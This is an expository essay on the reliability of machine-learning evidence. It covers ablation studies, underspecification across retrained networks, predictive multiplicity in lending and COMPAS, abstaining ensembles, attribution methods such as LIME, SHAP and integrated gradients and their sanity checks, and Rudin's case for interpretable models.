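An ablation can give strong evidence that a part helps in the model tested, but it may mislead about what the part does, because parts can substitute for one another. Suppose an image classifier with both batch normalization and residual connections is 92% accurate. Removing either one reduces its accuracy to 91%, and removing both reduces it to 80%. A team that removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although accuracy depends heavily on having at least one of them. Finding this out requires testing a fourth model with both parts removed, and with ten parts there are 1,024 possible combinations. Hugging Face's team could test only a small fraction of the combinations.

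A change that improves average accuracy can also reduce accuracy on some of the data. For example, a new layer might change an X-ray network's accuracy from 90% to 91.5% on films from the fixed machine and to 81.5% on films from portable ones. If 5% of the test films are portable, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, and the team would adopt a layer that makes the network worse for some patients.

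In 2018 Rahimi and colleagues proposed reporting practices that would help with both problems. They wanted researchers to test each change alone and some changes in combination, and to report results by category as well as in total. They also asked for tests on data unlike the usual test set, and for at least one case in which the new method did not help. Finally, they wanted older methods tuned as carefully as the new one, because a poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

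The recommendation to tune each design separately differs from that of Fedus and colleagues, who advised keeping the settings fixed as far as possible. Zhao's team followed their advice. Fixed settings show what a developer can expect from adding a part to an existing recipe, while separate tuning shows how well each design can perform. Separate tuning takes far more computation, however, and favors the design that gets the most attempts. A paper that reports only one of these results should make clear which it is.

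Both comparisons recommend repeated runs, so that readers can tell an improvement from luck. Zhao and colleagues estimate that on their tests, a gain of less than half a percentage point could be due to the seed alone. They also recommend checking whether a design still trains at a larger size, and testing abilities as well as loss when a change affects attention. These checks would make it easier to predict whether a design will work in another model, but the finished network would still need testing.

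An ablation compares architectures, but a hospital relies on one trained network. Zhao's team trained their 1.2-billion-weight baseline a second time, using the same code, data and settings on a different brand of processor. The average accuracy was 48.20% the first time and 48.21% the second. On one of the 12 tests, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the first network scored 58.7% and the second scored 61.7%.

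## Experiments that retrain equally accurate networks

If retrained networks often differ as much as Zhao's two baselines did on yes-or-no questions, a hospital cannot learn how its own network behaves by looking at the architecture or the record of another network trained the same way. Researchers can check how often such differences occur by retraining a network many times while changing only details that seem unimportant.

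D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained several systems built for practical use. They were looking for underspecification, in which copies of a system with equal held-out accuracy behave differently in other settings.

One of their examples is an epidemic forecast, which involves no neural network. In a standard model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. If early case counts show a growth rate of 0.2 a day, $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ fit them as well as $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. In the team's simulations, the forecast depended on the value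 of $D$ at which the computer began its search. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious. A neural network often has more weights than training examples, so its data can leave far more values undetermined.

### Photographs and retinal scans

To detect underspecification, researchers retrain a network several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirm that the copies score almost equally on held-out data. They then run stress tests on the copies, using data that differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. If every copy does equally badly, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data. If their scores differ widely, the behaviour being tested depends on chance differences between training runs.

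The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
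| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs followed a bell curve, the best of the 50 copies would get about 25% right and the worst about 14%. The choice of test photographs cannot explain this spread, because with 50,000 photographs it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on the altered images. But the seed mattered less for objects in unusual settings, where all the copies did badly by nearly the same amount.

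The medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. They measured how reliably each copy ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones, and the copies varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.007.

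Two of the copies also differed in calibration, which is how closely a network's predicted risks match actual rates of disease. If a well-calibrated network assigns a 30% risk to a group of eyes, about 30% of them are diseased. The two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get errors in its risk estimates that another clinic, using a retrained copy of the same network, would not.

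The evidence from a skin-condition classifier was weaker. Ten copies seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four types the team tested (p = 0.03). A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise that p-value to 0.12. The team called these results exploratory.

### Varying the architecture

All 50 image classifiers had the same architecture, so any explanation of why that architecture works would apply equally to the best and the worst of them. Such an explanation would therefore not be enough to predict a network's failures, though it may still be necessary, as step 2 of the four-step argument claims.

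The team derived a similar result for a network simple enough to analyse mathematically, of a kind Rahimi and Recht had studied long before the alchemy speech. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and only the second is trained. As these networks grow, any two with different random first layers have practically the same error on ordinary data. Yet a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one of the networks, can triple its error while hardly affecting the other. The theory predicts that such a weakness exists, but finding it requires examining the particular network.

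Most of these experiments varied the seed and provide little direct evidence about architecture. One exception involved a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The team trained 15 versions, using five seeds with each of three designs for the unit that carries information from one time step to the next. On the standard test, the versions' scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that accounts for how rare the injury is.

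Doctors order extra blood tests for patients who worry them, so a network can use the timing and number of tests as clues to a patient's risk. Because another hospital may schedule its tests differently, the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes lowered the scores and made them more spread out, and the spread depended on both the design of the unit and the seed. In two networks that differed only in their seeds, the changes reversed decisions at mostly different moments in patients' records. The designer's unexplained choice of unit was thus one of at least two arbitrary choices that affected the result.

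Researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, from different random seeds. They scored the copies on a test that rewards models for preferring sensible sentences without favoring stereotypes. The scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Anyone comparing those six models using one network of each could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of architecture. D'Amour and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained network, and that researchers need to test several seeds before drawing conclusions about its architecture.

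The image experiments show that larger changes to a network or its training can affect accuracy much more than the seed does. A bigger classifier, first trained on about 300 million other images, identified 55.5% of the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. The two differed in size, training data and design, so the architecture may not explain the gap.

Some design choices leave less to chance in training. In a preliminary experiment, the team removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and the model scored just as well on held-out records. That version cannot react to a change in the recorded time of day. This rules out a particular failure, so a hospital could reasonably give weight to the design rationale.

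### Failures that every copy shares

Retraining will not reveal a mistake that improves a network's accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier, reported by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied heavily on surgical ink visible in the photographs. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

Suppose doctors had marked 80 of 100 cancers and 5 of 100 harmless lesions in ink. A network that looked only for ink would classify 175 of the 200 correctly, or 87.5%. In a clinic that photographs lesions before anyone marks them, it would miss every cancer. Retraining with new seeds would probably produce more networks that use the ink, because using it raises the score. Those networks would agree with one another even when they were wrong. To prevent this, the developers would need photographs without ink or another way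 to stop the network from using it.

Some shortcuts fall between these cases because a network can fit the training data with or without them. If all the birds in a training set are in the countryside and all the cars are in cities, a network can tell them apart by shape or by background. Every retrained copy may use the background if that is easier to learn, and comparing the copies would then not reveal that shape also works.

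Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, search for such alternatives by training several networks together and penalizing them for relying on the same features. For each network they compute the input gradient, a list showing how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty for two networks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ is

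$$\cos^2(g_1, g_2) = \frac{(g_1 \cdot g_2)^2}{\|g_1\|^2\,\|g_2\|^2}.$$

The penalty is about 0.92 for the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), and zero for (3, 4) and (4, −3), where the two networks respond to unrelated changes. A further penalty keeps the networks from satisfying the rule with meaningless variations in single pixels.

Teney and colleagues applied this method to questions about pictures and obtained three networks that gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image. They conclude that held-out accuracy cannot identify the network that will do best on a different kind of data without further assumptions. Experiments that change only the seed may therefore underestimate how much the training data leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues say the same of their own experiments.

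### Disagreement about individual people

Equally accurate models can also disagree on ordinary data, which Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) call predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Suppose two classifiers each make the correct yes-or-no decision on 900 of 1,000 loan applicants. They disagree about an applicant only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagree on 100 + 100 = 200 applicants if they share no errors, and on 80 if they share 60. In general, if the best model has error rate $R$ and a competitor's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, they disagree on at most a share $2R + \varepsilon$ of people, so more accurate models have less room to disagree.

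The architecture can be the source of the conflict. In an example from the paper, there are 100 cases with two features, and the right answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. The four combinations are equally common. No linear classifier can get more than 75 cases right, and four different ones reach 75, each failing on a different combination. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases. A small network with a hidden layer can compute

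$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. It gets all 100 right, so there is nothing left to disagree about. Here a designer could say in advance why one architecture is better and which people would benefit.

Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree, using records connected with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time. Among linear classifiers whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, they found one that disagreed with the best classifier on 17% of predictions. For 44% of people, at least one of these classifiers disagreed with the best one. In a related data set on violent crime, this share was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

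Anyone can read the weights of these classifiers, so multiplicity is not limited to black boxes. Multiplicity is also easy to underestimate. The team fitted 1,100 models with standard software, varying only the strength of two penalties on large weights, and found conflicting predictions for just 10% of people.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, ask how often two models from the same training procedure would agree about a given person. They train $B$ models on different random samples of the training data. If $B_1$ of the models say yes and $B_0$ say no, the person's self-consistency is

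$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

With 101 models, a vote of 101 to 0 gives a self-consistency of 1, while a vote of 51 to 50 gives about 0.5. In the second case, the decision depends on which model the developer happened to keep.

The team applied this measure to COMPAS with random forests, which combine many simple decision trees. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. These experiments varied the training sample, so they do not isolate the effect of a seed or an architecture. But they show that the average error rate can be stable even when some decisions are close to coin tosses.

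### Whether an arbitrary decision is unfair

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that a developer choosing among equally accurate models can favour another value, such as fairness, without giving up accuracy. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that firms making decisions about housing, jobs and credit should have a duty to look for less discriminatory models. But having several models to choose from also makes a decision harder to justify to a rejected applicant, who can ask why the firm did not use an equally accurate model that would have accepted her.

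Adding criteria may not narrow the choice to one model. Marx's team searched the near-best COMPAS models for the one with the smallest racial gap in accuracy and found 102 with gaps within one percentage point of the smallest. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites one result that multiplicity is inevitable when the data are finite, and another that extra requirements during model selection do not resolve it for deep learning.

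Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the person it affects. Their argument bears on the objection, which seems natural, that nobody should lose a loan because of a random seed. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". An algorithm's decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained, because it follows rules. They think the most plausible complaint is that the lender chose a method that serves the lender's own aims badly, but an applicant has no general right to have a lender pursue its profits efficiently. A lender who rejects her because of her race does wrong her, but the wrong is discrimination and would remain even if the policy were profitable.

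Creel and Hellman are concerned with scale. If a qualified applicant has a 10% chance of rejection by each of ten lenders, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion, but it rises to one in ten if they all use the same model. The same harm can arise when lenders use different algorithms based on the same data. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend breaking up this uniformity, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove arbitrariness from each decision.

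Their argument concerns fields such as hiring and lending, where no fixed criteria determine the right decision. It applies less easily to hospitals, which owe patients a competent diagnosis. If retraining the network with a new random seed would reverse its reading of a patient's X-ray, one of the two readings is wrong, and the hospital has a reason to re-examine the X-ray whether or not the arbitrariness is unfair.

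### Evidence that different architectures converge

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that networks built in different ways can also turn out very similar, even in their internal representations. For example, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, classify images about as well as transformers when researchers match the computation, data and training recipe.

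Equal average accuracy across architectures weakens the claim that a designer's unexplained preference for one of them puts users at risk. But experiments on underspecification also start with equally accurate networks, and two networks that are each 90% accurate can still disagree about up to 200 people in 1,000.

Image generators provide stronger evidence because researchers can compare their individual outputs. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Diffusion models with different architectures often produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Architecture therefore seems to matter little for pictures like the training data, though the models may still disagree on a new kind of input.

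The evidence about internal representations is harder to interpret because, as researchers reported in 2026, apparent convergence between networks depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose one network places three X-rays at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. A measure based on nearest neighbours gives a perfect match, since each X-ray has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but a measure based on distances does not.

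Convergence could have drawbacks for users. If differently built networks learn the same things from the same data, a clinic cannot avoid an error like the one with surgical ink by switching architectures, and a rejected loan applicant gains little from going to another lender.

### Stress tests, ensembles and abstention

Developers can use stress tests to choose among copies as well as to find problems. A team that needed to identify pixelated photographs could gain about five percentage points over the average copy by picking the best of the 50 image classifiers. But a copy's score on one stress test is a poor guide to its scores on others. The underspecification experiments included 100 versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and their scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. A hospital would therefore need to test the network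 under each condition it cares about, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier retrains it, even if the overall accuracy stays the same.

A developer can also keep all the copies and let them vote. Cooper and colleagues let the ensemble abstain when the models disagree too much, leaving the decision to a person. In their main experiments, the ensemble answers only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. They also tried a double ensemble, in which each voter is itself an ensemble. These voters disagree less, so the double ensemble abstains less often. The table gives results for random forests on census records and on mortgage applications from New York.

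| Measure | Single model | Ensemble that abstains | Double ensemble that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records: all errors | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Mortgages, Hispanic or Latino applicants: false negatives | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Mortgages, other applicants: false negatives | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

The improvement comes partly from leaving out hard cases, because the ensembles' figures cover only the cases they decided, while the single model had to decide every case. The error rate was close to 40% on the census records that the simpler ensemble left undecided, so it abstained on cases where a model was likely to be wrong. Abstaining can also leave people with many cases to decide. With a threshold of 0.75, the simpler ensemble would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS cases. The gap between the two groups of mortgage applicants widened slightly, from 0.7 points to 1.1 with the simpler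 ensemble and 2.2 with the double one.

A stricter rule would be to abstain whenever any model of nearly equal accuracy disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that the abstention rate would then equal the share of people who receive conflicting predictions. Under this rule, Marx's classifiers would make no prediction for 44% of people.

Training many copies takes little compute for random forests but a lot for large networks. Training 101 copies of a model like SmolLM3 would take roughly 28 million processor-hours. Developers can avoid most of this computation by repeating only the last stage of training, as D'Amour's team did with the retinal network, although the BERT experiments showed that the seed of the earlier stage matters too.

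Voting also works poorly if many of the networks share a weakness. D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average of equally accurate networks may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen network. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because a hospital can measure it before anyone knows the correct diagnoses. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings. A similar rise after a hospital installed a new scanner would be a good reason to check the results. But if every copy had learned to look for surgical ink, they could all agree that an unmarked cancer was harmless, and the hospital would get no warning.

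## Methods that explain single outputs, and how they were tested

An explanation method might reveal a shortcut that every retrained copy has learned, such as the surgical ink. The most common kind, attribution, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. If the ink in a photograph received a high score, the developers would know what to fix. Three widely used attribution methods are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients.

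### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model that a person can run, even if the weights are secret. To explain one output, the software:

1. divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image;
2. makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed;
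3. runs the model on every copy;
4. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original;
5. finds the weighted sum of a few parts that best matches the model's outputs.

The coefficients in that sum are the attributions. If $f(z)$ is the model's output on copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the simple approximation and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the copy, the software looks for the $g$ that minimizes

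$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2.$$

Suppose a lender's network scores an application 0.10 without two facts about the applicant, 0.30 with only fact A, 0.20 with only fact B, and 0.70 with both. If the complete application has a weight of 1, the two partial ones 0.5 each, and the empty one 0.1, the best approximation under these weights starts at −0.10 and adds 0.44 for A and 0.34 for B. It predicts 0.68 for the complete application, close to the actual 0.70, but −0.10 for the empty one, far from the actual 0.10. The second error is acceptable in LIME because the method is meant to describe the model only near the case in question.

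Ribeiro and Singh's team tried LIME on a support vector machine, an older kind of model than a neural network, that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME gave high scores to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

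Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. A weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even near the original input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's explanations are also somewhat uncertain because it removes parts at random.

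### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule to the features of an input, in a method called SHAP. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order.

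The lender's network has two features, so there are two orders in which to add them. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 0.50. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.60.

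For a set $F$ of features, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution. LIME can produce the same values if its weights change. In the loan example, it would give 0.35 and 0.25 instead of 0.44 and 0.34 if its approximation matched the empty and complete applications exactly and gave the two partial ones equal weight.

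The proof does not specify what it means to leave a feature out. Most networks need a value for every input, so the software usually substitutes values from other people's records and averages the results. If it treats the features as independent, it may combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's 25 years of employment. The training data contains no such person, so the network's output may be meaningless, but it still affects the attribution. The software also has to approximate for larger inputs, because even ten features can be added in about 3.6 million orders.

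### Integrated gradients

A quicker method is to use the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input. A computer can calculate it from the network's weights for all the inputs at once. But the gradient can miss an important input. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a region's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of the brightness.

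Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a network $F$, the integrated gradient of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the brightness example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

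The eleven-weight X-ray network can be worked out by hand. Its inputs are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and a black film would be 0, 0 and 0. Along the path from the black film to this one, the first unit's sum rises from −0.3 to 0.7, so the unit is active for the last 70% of the way. The second unit is assumed to stay at zero throughout. While the first unit is active, the score rises 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 times as fast as the first region's brightness, so that region's attribution is 0.8 × 3.0 × 0.7 = 1.68. By the same calculation, the second region receives −0.56 and the third 0.28. The three add up to 1.40, the difference between the score of −0.9 for a black film and 0.5 for this one. This property, called completeness, holds in general.

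The method usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but its results depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black region always has an attribution of zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. That would be misleading for a collapsed lung, where a dark area is the evidence.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Suppose a lender sets a loan limit equal to the smaller of two amounts, 1 based on income and 3 based on collateral. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients credit the whole limit to income, because the income-based amount is the smaller one. Shapley values credit half to each, because neither amount raises the limit without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers somewhat subjective. They had also argued that only integrated gradients meet a certain list of reasonable requirements,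 but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meet, though users still have to decide which requirements they care about.

### Randomizing the weights

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large network, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a minimum standard for saliency maps, which show attributions as pictures with the important pixels highlighted. If randomizing the network's weights leaves a map unchanged, the map cannot explain what the network learned.

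"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its saliency maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

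The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

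Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the team randomized several layers, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had become unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture's shapes appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned. A radiologist judging these maps by eye could mistake an untrained network's map for a trained one's.

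*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later complicated the verdict on Guided Backpropagation by finding that the test results depend on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, both ordinary and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the original division more closely, since all the methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

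Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a transformer designed to show how each patch of an image contributes to the answer, and reports that randomizing the weights greatly changed the maps. Passing is weak evidence, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

### A theorem about what attributions can reveal

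People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. A rejected applicant who sees that income contributed +0.3 to her score may conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can fail to improve on guessing.

Suppose two models use income as their only input, and both give a score of 0.2 at a baseline income of $20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's income of $40,000. The first model's score rises steadily, while the second's climbs to 0.7 at $30,000 and then falls. Completeness forces income's attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, in both models, but earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

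The theorem extends this to many inputs and covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem mainly requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as the class of ReLU networks does.

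Now take any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of being right on the least favourable rising model, and the specificity its chance on the least favourable falling one. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule was right at least 90% of the time about models whose output rises, its guaranteed accuracy for models whose output falls could be no more than 10%. Tossing a coin is just as good, because its 50% accuracy for each kind also adds up to 100%.

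This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for networks used in practice. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature, and whether the output responded to that feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people rarely use saliency maps to learn about a single pixel.

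The plain gradient is reliable for tiny changes, since it measures their effect on the output. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. Testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 trials. A hospital worried about surgical ink could likewise erase the ink from some photographs and see whether the diagnoses change.

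*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The usual test of an attribution is to remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the output falls. A related test keeps only those features. Both are supposed to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model does, but an explanation can pass one and fail the other. For example, a network might report pneumonia if it detects either of two shadows, and an explanation might name only one of them. The explanation fails the first test, because the network still detects the other shadow when the named one is removed, but it passes the second, because the named shadow is enough to produce the same output. If the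 network needed both shadows, the results would be reversed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such measures and notes that they are not equivalent. One checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that every complete method passes automatically. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise treats the conflict between common criteria as a problem that users must deal with.

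Even a single test can rank the methods differently depending on how it removes a feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) showed that rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels, for example noise or a plausible reconstruction of the scene. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark made of small separate tests, points out that most existing measures can only rank methods against each other, because the true attributions are unknown.

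*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition. Attributions should predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the input, and the changes should be of a kind included in the model's training. Gradients fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that delete parts of the input fail because the model was never trained on such inputs. The paper proposes including masked text in training, which makes explanation depend partly on how developers build the model.

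The most direct recent evidence comes from experiments that alter part of a model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. The rank correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was about 0.26 in a linear version of the experiment and 0.28 in one that used a small neural network. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the features perfectly, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Both correlations were statistically significant but modest. Neither SHAP nor integrated gradients did significantly better than chance at predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the linear version, the model's plain weights predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

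So the newest work agrees fairly well with the theorem and the sanity checks. Attributions contain some information about what a model uses, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if an input changed. Researchers also have no accepted way to measure how reliable any one explanation is. Attributions are still useful for raising suspicions that a developer can then test directly, as LIME did with the word "Posting".

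### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop relying on such explanations for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation that reproduced a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell in which 10% of cases it disagrees.

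An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map for "Siberian husky" is almost identical to the map for "transverse flute".

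One of the models she recommends instead, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

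Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth and gives further evidence:

- In a 2018 competition on credit risk, organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize.
- When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more by reading its models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

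She also gives a reason to expect this. If many different models fit the data about equally well, as in the retraining experiments, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible, but all the good models might be complicated, and a simple one can be hard to find even if it exists. CORELS searches for the rules that minimize the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to avoid checking them all.

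One objection is that Rudin's examples are mostly tables, with columns such as age and prior arrests that already mean something. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. The COMPAS comparison is even weaker evidence about deep learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and by Rudin's account it would probably be readable if its owners published it. She accepts much of this. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, and she agrees that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech.

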